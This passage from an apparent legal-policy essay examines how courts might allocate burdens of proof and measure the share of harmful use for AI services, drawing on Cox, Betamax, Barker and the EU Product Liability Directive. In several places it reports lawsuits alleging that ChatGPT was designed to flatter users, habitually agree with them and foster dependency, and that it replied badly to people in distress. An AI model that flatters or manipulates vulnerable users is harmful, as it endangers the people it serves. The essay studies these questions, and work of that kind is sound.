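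Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She thought the earlier decisions had left room for other kinds of fault, particularly aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for knowingly helping a wrong succeed. In her view, the music companies failed because their notices identified only an internet connection, so Cox could not tell who in a household, a university dormitory or a smaller provider's customer base had done the copying. She also reasoned that indifference to the copying did not amount to intent to help it.

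She also pointed out that the majority's rule left internet providers little reason to meet the condition Congress had set for their legal shield, which was to have a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Under that rule, a provider could knowingly connect a company whose website hosts only pirated material and face no liability. The harmful share in that example is 100% for the customer but negligible for the service as a whole, which is what counts under Thomas's test.

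Legal commentators saw the decision as a sharp break. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected the older standard, under which a company was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. If so, the reasoning used against Napster is no longer enough on its own. Posner's extra burden, which required a service to prove that preventing infringement would cost too much, is also hard to reconcile with the decision. A later court could still shift the burden of production as he did, because the burden of persuasion would stay with the copyright owner.

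In American copyright law, the percentage of infringing use no longer decides contributory liability over most of its range. Suppose 5% of one service's use and 60% of another's is infringing, and neither company has encouraged it. Neither is liable, because even 40% lawful use is clearly substantial. If the first company advertises itself as the place to get free films, it becomes liable for the resulting infringement, although 95% of its use is lawful. A percentage can support a claim of inducement, as Waterman's did, but the claimant must prove intent mostly from what the company said and did.

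The old argument remains unresolved for products with almost no lawful use. Thomas took his definition of a tailored service from Ginsburg's opinion in Grokster, but he did not adopt her demand for firmer evidence from the defendant, and his statement of what a copyright owner "must show" suggests that the owner bears the burden. Breyer had summed up the Betamax rule as protecting a product unless people will use it almost exclusively to infringe. No majority has said whether 10% lawful use is enough, or the 1.2% of requests that Waterman found to be lawful. Nor has one said how much weight a court should give to future uses.

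Vicarious liability also survives, since the justices declined to review it in the Cox case. It applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and fails to use its right and ability to stop it. Wood refused to extend the Betamax defense to such claims, so a large lawful share may not defeat them. A large infringing share can be strong evidence, however, because it helps show that infringement draws customers. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because it found that the company earned no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' copying.

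## Who should carry the burden for an AI system

The Betamax rule binds American courts only in copyright cases. In both Betamax and Cox, the Supreme Court was deciding when a company is liable for its customers' copying. If a customer uses a chatbot to write scam letters to a pensioner, or an image service to make fake nudes of a classmate, the company's lawyers can cite Betamax only as an analogy, and a judge may find it unpersuasive.

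One reason to doubt the analogy is that ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, does not require the claimant to prove what share of uses is harmful. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict product liability, which applies even to a careful manufacturer, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A driver whose brakes failed does not have to show that they fail on any particular share of trips.

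The share can still matter as evidence. Jurors deciding whether a company should have added a safeguard will want to know how often the harm occurs. The share can also matter in cases about what a company told the public. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in their own states' courts. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states need not show that most conversations are dangerous, but a reliable count of dangerous answers could help either side.

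### What a developer can see and Sony could not

Sony could not see how buyers used its video recorders after it sold them. A company that offers an AI model as a hosted service, running it on its own servers, takes part in every use because its computers receive each request and produce the answer. The company can refuse a request, close an account or quickly change the model. It may also keep a usage log.

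The developer of an open-weight model is much closer to Sony. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own computer, and the developer does not learn what they do with it.

| | Sony in 1978 | Hosted AI service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with users after the sale or release | None | At every request | None, unless the developer also hosts the model |
| Power to refuse one particular use | None | Yes | Only what the developer trained into the model beforehand |
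| Power to change the product later | Only in new machines | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in new versions; old copies stay in use |
| Who can find out how people use it | Either side, by survey | Mostly the company | Nobody completely |

The studios that sued over the Betamax could survey its owners. But a plaintiff suing a hosted AI service has no list of its customers, and few customers would admit in a survey to making fake nudes of their colleagues.

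Many services also involve two companies. A bank may deploy a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The developer's servers handle the text of each request, but only the bank knows who the customer was and whether money later went missing. A court that puts a burden on "the AI company" would have to specify which company it means.

Even the company that sees a request may not know what it is for. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Whether or not the court accepts that defense, chat logs contain only the conversation, and the harm often happens elsewhere. The claimant usually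 has the evidence of that harm, such as medical records, fake pictures or the records of an emptied bank account. The developer has nearly all the evidence about how people in general use the product, but often little about what happened to a particular person.

### Extending the Betamax rule or replacing it

Lawyers who advise technology companies see the Cox ruling as good news for AI developers. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter reasons that AI platforms, like internet access and the video recorder, have substantial lawful uses. A developer that does not market, design or steer its tool toward infringement should not be liable merely because some users make infringing copies with it, even if the developer knows they do. The firm warns that companies that promote infringing uses or build workflows specifically for unauthorized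 copying may still be liable.

This argument is strong within copyright. A general chatbot clearly has substantial lawful uses, such as fixing spreadsheets and drafting letters, and no survey is needed to show it. Outside copyright, a lawyer can borrow the policy behind the argument, which is that a claimant injured by a few users should not be able to take a useful product away from everyone else. But that policy made most sense for a machine that a court could only ban or leave alone, whereas a judge can order a hosted service to block one kind of request and leave the rest running. The analogy would also give little help to a service that only removes the clothes from photographs.

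The best argument against extending the rule is that the company has a continuing relationship with its users. In April 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss the *New York Times*'s contributory infringement claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, partly because those companies, unlike Sony, were still dealing with their users when the alleged infringement happened. That reasoning is now much weaker in contributory infringement cases, because Cox won even though it also dealt with its subscribers every day and had received notices about particular ones.

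The relationship still matters for vicarious liability, where a company's ability to stop the infringement counts against it. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, reserve the right to suspend people who break its rules. A developer that monitors its users therefore takes on more legal risk than one that releases a model and has no further involvement. A rule that suited companies unable to monitor use may reward companies that choose not to.

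The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued in 2007 that the Supreme Court should have borrowed from product liability instead of patent law in the Sony case. Under their test, a court would ask whether a different design was feasible when the company made the product, and whether it would have reduced the harm by more than it reduced the product's usefulness. They thought Sony would have won anyway, because the alternatives available in the 1970s would have hurt viewers and done little for the studios.

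A 2025 proposal in a New York University law journal applies this test to AI and widens it. A court would consider the developer's conduct as well as the software's design, including whether the developer filtered requests and outputs, attacked its own model before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming), cut off repeat offenders, or let outside researchers examine the model. A statute would give developers who took reasonable precautions some protection against vicarious liability.

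Such a test is attractive because no court has to decide what percentage of lawful use is enough. To know whether a filter was worth having, a judge would still need the harmful share with and without it, and some idea of how many innocent requests it would block. The developer can run that comparison on its own system, but an outsider usually cannot. The proposal also lists other difficulties: safeguards change quickly, developers are secretive about them, and a company may hesitate to invent a safeguard that a court could later treat as compulsory. Since Cox, a lower court could not adopt the test for contributory infringement without action by Congress or the Supreme Court.

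### All the burden on one side

When a figure for harmful use matters in a case and nobody has it yet, the traditional rule is that the claimant must prove everything, as the studios had to. This keeps weak claims out of court and protects a company from having to account for itself whenever somebody is angry. It also suits open-weight models, because the developer can't see how they are used any better than the claimant can. It works badly for a hosted service. The claimant can try to get the logs in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which a court can order one side to hand evidence to the other, but she must then pay somebody to interpret them. If she cannot, the company wins for lack of evidence that only it could have supplied.

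Requiring the developer to prove everything would remove that difficulty but create a worse one. Anyone could file a complaint, and the developer would then have to show that its product is mostly harmless. Developers would often pay to settle, even when the complaint had no merit.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, worked out which of these two answers costs less. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and each can present it at some cost.

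If the claimant has the burden, she presents the evidence only when it supports her, because otherwise she would pay to present it and still lose. The defendant never presents the evidence, because he wins without it when it favors him and does not want to show it when it does not. So the only cost is the claimant's, and it arises only when her claim is true. If the defendant has the burden, the roles reverse, and the only cost is what he pays to disprove the claim when it is false.

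Write P for the chance that the claim is true. A court that wants to keep costs down should put the burden on the claimant when

P × (claimant's cost of proof) < (1 − P) × (defendant's cost of proof)

and on the defendant otherwise. Say the claim is that an image service produces more fake nudes than the law tolerates, and that it would cost the claimant 5 units to prove it and the developer 1 unit to disprove it, since the developer already has the logs.

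| Chance that the claim is true | Expected cost if the claimant has the burden | Expected cost if the developer has it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Claimant |
| 30% | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | Developer |

With these costs, the developer should carry the burden only if more than about one claim in six (17%) is true. People who argue that developers should carry it because they have the data account for the cost of evidence but not for how often claims are true. If nine claims in ten are false, the developer would have to spend money disproving all nine, which outweighs its fivefold cost advantage.

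The assumption that both sides know what the evidence shows fits AI poorly. Someone suing a chatbot company does not know what is in its logs. Hay and Spier recognize this problem in discovery, where a claimant may rationally demand and search through files that turn out to be useless. If the woman suing the image service has to search before she knows whether she has a case, she spends her 5 units whether or not the claim is true, far more than the developer's 0.9. She may also decide that 5 units is too much for one chance in ten and drop the case. Dropping it adds nothing to Hay and Spier's measure, which counts litigation expenses but leaves out the losses from wrong outcomes, which a regulator would also care about.

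There is a serious opposing argument that the claimant should have to prove what the developer did. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats lawsuits as a way to influence how people behave beforehand, and finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. Hay and Spier, by contrast, find that under their assumptions, who bears the burden does not affect how careful a defendant is, provided the legal standard of care is sensible. Neither result gives much reason to put the burden on a claimant who cannot get the evidence at all, since the company would then have little to fear from a lawsuit.

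### A first showing by the claimant

Under a third arrangement, the burden shifts to the developer once the claimant produces some evidence of a problem, and the developer must then produce its data. Posner shifted the burden to Aimster in this way when its users' files were encrypted. American courts do the same in employment cases. If women who lost their jobs show that their employer treated similar men better, the employer must give a reason.

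Hay and Spier's formula helps explain how much evidence the claimant should need, based on how much likelier that evidence would be if her claim were true than if it were false. In their illustration, the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and defendants obey the law 90% of the time. The burden should move to the defendant only if a guilty defendant is more than six times as likely as an innocent one to leave such evidence. With the costs of 5 and 1 used above, and the same 10% starting chance of guilt, the threshold falls to 1.8 times. Evidence about four times as likely if the defendant is guilty would raise the chance of guilt to 30%.

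A low threshold is justified when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, but some popular kinds of evidence would still not reach it. A newspaper story about one person who made a fake nude with a service proves very little about the service as a whole. If a company has 100 million users, there will be such stories whether one user in a million misuses the service or one in fifty does. A test is better evidence. For example, an expert might send the service 200 ordinary requests for fake nudes of a consenting volunteer and find that it carries out 60 of them. This shows that the service will make such pictures on request, which is a good deal likelier if the company has not been trying hard to stop them, though it does not show what share of customers ask for them. No judge will be able to calculate the ratio exactly, so the formula is more useful as a warning against weak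 evidence than as a procedure.

For open-weight models, a test of this kind may be the best evidence available, and both sides can run it. The reason for moving the burden is therefore much weaker.

Once the developer has produced its data, the claimant still carries the burden of persuasion, and she loses if the judge remains undecided. That seems the right default for a disputed percentage, because the developer has to disclose its data but is not held liable for uncertainty that remains after an honest count.

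### A forklift accident and the chatbot cases

California goes further in cases about dangerous designs. In August 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a large machine like a forklift, on a building site in Santa Cruz. He was filling in for the regular operator and had little training. As he raised a load of lumber on a steep slope, his coworkers thought they saw the load tip and shouted at him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts blamed the loader's lack of stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that he should have used a crane on such ground, and that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury found for the manufacturer, ten to two.

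In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to ask whether a loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use." Tobriner (1978) gave claimants two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tobriner put this burden on the manufacturer because the feasibility and cost of other designs are technical matters "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer." He specified that the burden of persuasion shifts, not merely the duty to produce evidence, so the manufacturer loses if the jury cannot tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

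Under *Barker*, jurors may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. The share of harmful uses would be evidence of how likely the danger is, and lawful uses would count among the benefits. Substantial lawful use is enough for the company to win under *Betamax*, but under *Barker* it is only one factor, and the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

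Under *Barker*, only the benefits of the challenged design count. If a family blames a chatbot's flattering manner for harm, the company would have to show what users gain from the flattery, or what they would lose if the company toned it down. The chatbot's ability to explain algebra would not count, because the family is not challenging it.

The claimant still has to connect the design to the injury, but the threshold is not high. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that a bus passenger who fell on a sharp turn had enough evidence to put the question of cause to a jury. Her evidence was photographs and her own account of having no handrail within reach. Most other American states have not followed California on the second step, and leave the claimant to prove that the risks outweigh the benefits.

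*Barker* matters for AI because many of the chatbot suits are in California. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their teenage son Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. Other families also sued, and on February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve of the suits be handled jointly (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported joint handling and the Raines opposed it.

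The petition for coordination alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to store intimate details, imitate human empathy, habitually agree with users, and prolong conversations, and that these design choices foster psychological dependency. These allegations do not require the families to prove what share of conversations go wrong. The lawyers say that the designs endanger a significant percentage of Americans, but that statement is rhetoric rather than an element of the claim.

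OpenAI's defense starts with causation, which the claimants must prove before any burden shifts. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the company's filing as saying that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT." OpenAI cites the suicidal thoughts he had reported having for years before he used the product, and his "unauthorized use" of it. If a jury accepts the argument on causation, the Raines lose the design claim and OpenAI never has to prove anything about benefits and risks. Causation depends on Adam's own conversations and history, so no figure for all users will settle it. If the Raines do prove causation, OpenAI would need usage data to show that the danger was rare and that the design was worth having.

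Another obstacle is that a chatbot may not count as a "product", and strict liability does not normally apply to services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a different chatbot, a Florida federal judge let a design-defect claim go ahead. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places that ruling in a wider trend of courts looking at what software does and how its makers designed it. But the ruling was preliminary, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that it left the question open and that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Mondaq also found no ruling in the Raine case on duty, defect or causation. At the start of December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company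 responsible.

Coordinating the cases lowers both costs in Hay and Spier's formula, and probably lowers the claimants' cost more. According to the petition, discovery would involve "terabytes of electronically stored data." No single family could afford to search that much data, but twelve families can share the expense. OpenAI can measure something once and use the result in every case.

### Missing data and the European rules

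Under the fourth arrangement, if a developer does not produce its data, or never kept any, the court treats the gap as evidence against the developer. Hay and Spier reason that if a defendant could have shown the court a perfectly reliable videotape of what happened and chose not to, the court can conclude that the tape would have hurt him, whatever the standard of proof.

Real gaps are rarely so clear. A company may have deleted its logs long before anybody complained, to protect users' privacy or save on storage. Under the American federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge may presume that lost data were unfavorable only if the company had a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit and destroyed them intending to deprive the other side of them. If the company was merely careless, the judge may impose only milder measures. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, but stops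 when it expects to be sued, is unlikely to be penalized under the rule.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further. It applies to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, so the question that *Garcia* left open does not arise. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 help in stages.

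A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If defect or cause is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

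This is the third arrangement, backed by the threat of the fourth. It avoids the main weakness of an American adverse inference, because the claimant does not have to show what the company intended. A court could still have trouble with a company that discloses all its evidence but has very little. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which does not include logs the company never kept. The claimant would then have to rely on the provision about excessive difficulty.

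The directive is also narrower than its reputation. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data. It would not compensate a pensioner who loses savings to a chatbot-written fraud, or a woman humiliated by fake nudes unless she could show a medically recognized psychological injury. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which will protect some open-weight developers, but not a company that builds the same model into a product it sells.

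In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of the gap. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for fraud or fake images therefore still depend largely on each country's own rules.

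### Objections to making developers produce data

Privacy is the most serious objection. Chat logs contain medical worries, affairs and confessions, mostly from people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A claimant who wants a percentage does not need to read them. The developer can count inside its own systems, or a neutral expert can read a random sample with the names removed and report only totals. Either method makes it harder for the claimant to check the work, which is reasonable when the conversations belong to strangers but harder to justify when their content is the issue in the case.

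Developers also worry about trade secrets, and some of the worry is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a filter decides what to block would help people get past it. Courts already handle this with orders that restrict who may see a document, and Article 9 requires European judges to consider confidentiality. Disclosing the harmful share may embarrass a developer, but a competitor could do very little with it.

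Small companies have a better case than large ones for not carrying the burden. In the earlier example, proof cost the developer 1 unit because it had orderly logs and staff who could analyze them. For a company of three people it might cost 5 units, the same as for the claimant. At a 30% chance that the claim is true, the expected cost is then 1.5 with the burden on the claimant and 3.5 with the burden on the company, so the burden should stay with the claimant. Many small deployers could not produce much evidence, because the larger company whose model they rent has the records. It makes more sense to send the request to that company and, as Article 9 does, limit it to what the dispute requires.

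Breyer's warning in the Grokster case that long trials put inventors at risk hardly applies to a duty to produce existing records after a first showing. It applies more to *Barker*, under which a jury decides in hindsight whether a new product was worth the risk, and the manufacturer loses if the jurors are unsure. A developer that launches something with uncertain benefits may reasonably fear that. California has had the rule since 1978 with no obvious shortage of inventors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a manufacturer, wherever it is based, is generally subject to the law of the place where people get hurt.

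The most practical difficulty is that a company can avoid producing unfavorable figures by not keeping any. If a court penalizes only developers whose logs look bad, lawyers will have good reason to advise deleting them. If it penalizes every developer without logs, companies will store intimate conversations for years in case somebody sues. A narrower duty would avoid most of this. A developer could keep running totals and a small random sample for a fixed period, and keep more only after it has credible evidence of a particular harm. Legislators or regulators would have to set that duty in advance, since it is unfair to draw conclusions from missing records that the company was never told to keep.

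An adverse inference makes no sense against an open-weight developer that never had access to the conversations, because the missing logs are no sign that the developer is hiding something. Some people think developers should not release powerful models this way because they cannot see or stop misuse. They may be right, but a court that used the rules of evidence to reach that result would be deciding a question of policy without saying so. A court can reasonably demand records of the testing the developer did before release.

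## Deciding what to count and what share would matter

A judge who orders a developer to produce figures on harmful use has to specify what to count. The harmful share is the number of harmful uses divided by the number of all uses, and calculating it requires choosing the unit of use, the kind of harm and the period. If the order leaves those choices open, the developer will make them, quite possibly in its own favor.

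### Accounts, requests and pictures

Suppose the image-editing service has perfect logs for one month. It refused 45,000 requests for fake nudes and carried out all other requests, producing one picture for each.

| Unit | All uses | Uses involving fake nudes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Editing sessions | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Requests | 5,000,000 | 60,000 | 1.2% |
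| Pictures produced | 4,955,000 | 15,000 | 0.3% |
| Pictures posted online | Unknown | 300 | Unknown |

The 200 accounts that asked for fake nudes made up 0.2% of accounts but sent 1.2% of requests, because each sent 300 such requests while an ordinary customer sent about 50 requests in all. Both figures are correct, and the claimant's lawyer will quote the 1.2% and the company's lawyer the 0.2%.

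The unit should fit the dispute. Accounts are the natural unit if the issue is whether people sign up mainly to make fake nudes, and pictures if the issue is what the company's computers made. The woman who sued probably cares most about the last row, because the pictures that other people see cause most of the harm. But the company's logs don't show what customers do with a picture after saving it. Her expert might find the 300 pictures on public forums, but nobody knows how many innocent pictures customers posted, so the best anyone can offer there is a count rather than a share.

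People without access to logs sometimes count press reports instead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the monthly number of media reports of AI incidents and hazards collected by the OECD. The number rose overall between January 2020 and August 2026, but the chart doesn't adjust for the growth in use over the same years. According to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025), ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. Reports could have tripled in that time while the risk per user fell.

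A lack of complaints is also poor evidence. Sony argued that much television was open to taping in part because only the two studios had sued. Blackmun, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court, called this irrelevant and said that the amount of infringing use had to be judged across the whole television market.

The denominator also depends on what counts as the product. If the image editor is one feature of a general assistant that handles a billion requests a month, the 60,000 requests for fake nudes are 1.2% of the editor's use and 0.006% of the assistant's. Blackmun faced a similar problem and left out uses of the Betamax that did not need its tuner. Likewise, if the claimant wants the court to change the editor, the total shouldn't include the assistant's help with spelling and tax forms, because people would still have that help afterwards.

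### OpenAI's figures for people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) shows how much the unit matters. It estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It also gave shares of users and of messages for possible psychosis or mania and for heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

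At 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. The message figures are harder to convert to counts because the company did not give the total number of messages. The last column below uses an illustrative average of 20 messages per user per week, or 16 billion in all. If the average were 10, every number in that column would be half as large.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week (at 20 per user) |
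|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thinking | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 8 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.6 million |
| Heavy emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 4.8 million |

The share of users is between three and seven times the share of messages, as one would expect, since people in distress also ask about recipes and homework. The image service showed the opposite pattern, with a few accounts sending a very large number of bad requests. The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people twice.

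The two suicide figures also measure different things, so it is slightly wrong to quote them as the same fact in different units. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Under the narrower definition, the message share would presumably be lower still.

For this kind of harm, a single message is a poor unit to count. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can be "spread across messages" or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A reviewer who judges each message separately could miss a person whose despair becomes clear only over an evening.

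These figures measure distress, not misuse. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has done nothing wrong, and any harm the product does comes from how it replies. A family suing OpenAI would want to know how often ChatGPT replied badly, but the published figures don't allow anyone to work that out. OpenAI estimated that it had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it gave no starting rate. It also reported that its new model handled 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations on these topics as intended. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people ChatGPT fails each week, because the company picked the test conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

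### Which uses count as harmful

A developer could count uses that break the law, uses that break its own rules, or uses that cause harm whether or not a law or rule forbids them. A count of unlawful uses fits most lawsuits best, but the law varies between countries and often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the person in a picture consented to it. Rule-breaking is easier to count, because the developer probably already has software that looks for it. But the developer also writes the rules, so it can lower its measured share of harmful uses by permitting something it used to ban, or raise it by banning legal erotic fiction.

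Lawful but damaging use is the hardest category to define, and it may matter most in the chatbot suits. Heavy emotional attachment to a chatbot breaks no law or rule. Experts also do not always agree on what a good reply looks like. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A court that relies on such ratings should expect a wide range of answers even if both sides' experts are honest.

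The harmful share depends on whether refused attempts count. In the image example, it is 1.2% of requests if they are included and 0.3% of pictures if they are left out. If refusals count, a company with a good filter looks worse than a company with no filter, because its customers keep rewording the request and trying again. If they don't count, the figure doesn't show how many customers came for fake nudes. A judge deciding how much harm the service did should leave refusals out, while one deciding what kind of business it is should include them. The company can report both figures with almost no extra work.

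The text of a request does not always show whether the use is harmful or lawful. A parent, a novelist and a poisoner might all ask in the same words which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an AI capability as "value neutral" until somebody's intentions and actions make it risky. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in computer security. Attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, so a request to find one is not necessarily misuse.

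The honest way to count such uses is to put them in their own category, as Waterman did with the few LimeWire files he could not classify. For an AI service, that category could be much larger. Suppose an expert reads 1,000 requests about software flaws and finds 20 that are clearly criminal, 600 that are clearly innocent and 380 that could be either. The harmful share is then somewhere between 2% and 40%. If the company were liable above 10%, the side with the burden of persuasion would probably lose, unless the history of the accounts helped to classify the 380.

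### Past, present and future use

The share of users who do something depends on the period counted. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share who show signs of suicidal planning in one week. If the same people show them every week, the share for a year is also 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it is 52 times as large, or 7.8%. The true yearly share must lie between the two, but the weekly figure alone is not enough to tell where. Sony benefited from the longest possible period when its survey found that 96% of owners had *ever* recorded a program they would otherwise have missed. A share of messages does not grow with the period like this, which is a good reason to ask for the shares of both users and messages.

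The Betamax test also lets a court consider future uses, because the product need only be "capable" of substantial lawful use. Breyer gave a good reason for this in the Grokster case when he noted that the home-video rental business grew up around the recorder, although the 1984 opinion never mentioned it. A judge who considered only how people used the recorder in 1978 would have missed one of its main uses.

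AI products change faster than video recorders did, and harmful uses can grow as well as lawful ones. A company may replace the model behind a service several times between the complaint and the trial. Users can change an open-weight model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because people can retrain the model in ways that weaken its safeguards. It proposes specifying in advance which events would require a new evaluation.

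A claimant seeking compensation needs figures for the time when she was hurt. For an order governing future conduct, the company's current practice and any change it can credibly promise matter more. A forecast is fair evidence for such an order if the side that benefits from it has to support it. Breyer's forecast that lawful file-swapping would grow shows the risk of relying on one that nobody has tested.

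### The copyright thresholds applied to AI

Once the share of harmful uses has been estimated, someone has to decide whether it is too high. The copyright cases contain three rough standards: Blackmun's "virtually all" and "a significant portion", and Breyer's lawful share of about 10%. The table applies them, by analogy, to three invented services.

| Service | Lawful share | "Virtually all" use harmful? | "Significant portion" lawful? | At least about 10% lawful? |
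|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 99% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Face-swapping site | 40% | No | Very probably | Yes |
| App that undresses photographs | 3% | Yes | Very probably not | No |

Each service gets the same result under every standard. The standards could give different results for a service with a lawful share of around 10%, but few AI products are likely to have a share near that, because general assistants are far above it and tools built for abuse are far below it.

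These standards are lenient because they were meant to test whether a product has a worthwhile lawful purpose, so they can't be used to decide whether it does too much harm. If 5% of an assistant's 800 million weekly users used it to hurt somebody, that would be 40 million people every week, and the assistant would still pass all three standards.

A legislature could set a stricter limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that Congress could write its own standards for this kind of copyright liability if it disliked the result in Cox. But a strict percentage would give parties a reason to litigate every choice about how to count. If the law capped fake nudes at 1% of use, the image service would comply if use were measured by accounts, sessions or pictures, but not if it were measured by requests.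 Copyright judges have so far avoided that dispute because the thresholds they apply are lenient.

### Rare uses that do great damage

For some harms even a strict percentage would be the wrong kind of limit. One ten-thousandth of a billion users is 100,000 people, so a company can accurately call a harmful use extremely rare while it affects a city's worth of victims. The number of victims also leaves out how badly each of them was hurt. A better measure multiplies three things:

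expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use leads to harm × size of the harm

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a month. Some customers use it to write scam letters, and a few want help attacking a city's water supply. The numbers are invented.

| | Scam letters | Attack on a water supply |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 10 (0.000001%) |
| Chance that one leads to the harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
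| Loss if it does | $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss a month | $2 million | $10 million |

The scam letters are 100,000 times as common as the water attacks, but their expected loss is one fifth as large. A regulator that divided its effort by share of use would spend nearly all of it on the scam letters.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is hard to support. Fraud reports can be used to estimate the chance that a scam letter works, but nobody has a record of attacks on water supplies from which to estimate the other chance. If it is really 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the scams become the bigger problem. Errors of that size are quite possible. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts and simulated experts, played by language models, estimated how much AI would add to the risk in a ransomware scenario. The human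 estimates were much higher, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The researchers called their results illustrative, and any single number of this kind should be treated the same way.

Expected loss also leaves out a difference that many people care about. The scams cost about 1,000 people $2,000 each every month. The water attack would most likely not happen for decades, but it would kill people, and a dollar figure captures deaths badly. A government can reasonably worry more about the attack than its expected loss alone would justify. A dispute over a use like this should be about the developer's tests and safeguards rather than whether the use made up ten or twenty conversations in a billion.

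### Harm that existing tools already allow

Fraudsters wrote letters before chatbots existed, so some of that $2 million would have been lost anyway. Suppose old templates would have succeeded with 9 letters in 10,000 and the chatbot's letters succeed with 10. The chatbot is responsible for a tenth of the losses, or $200,000 a month, and for more if it also leads people to send more letters, which it probably does.

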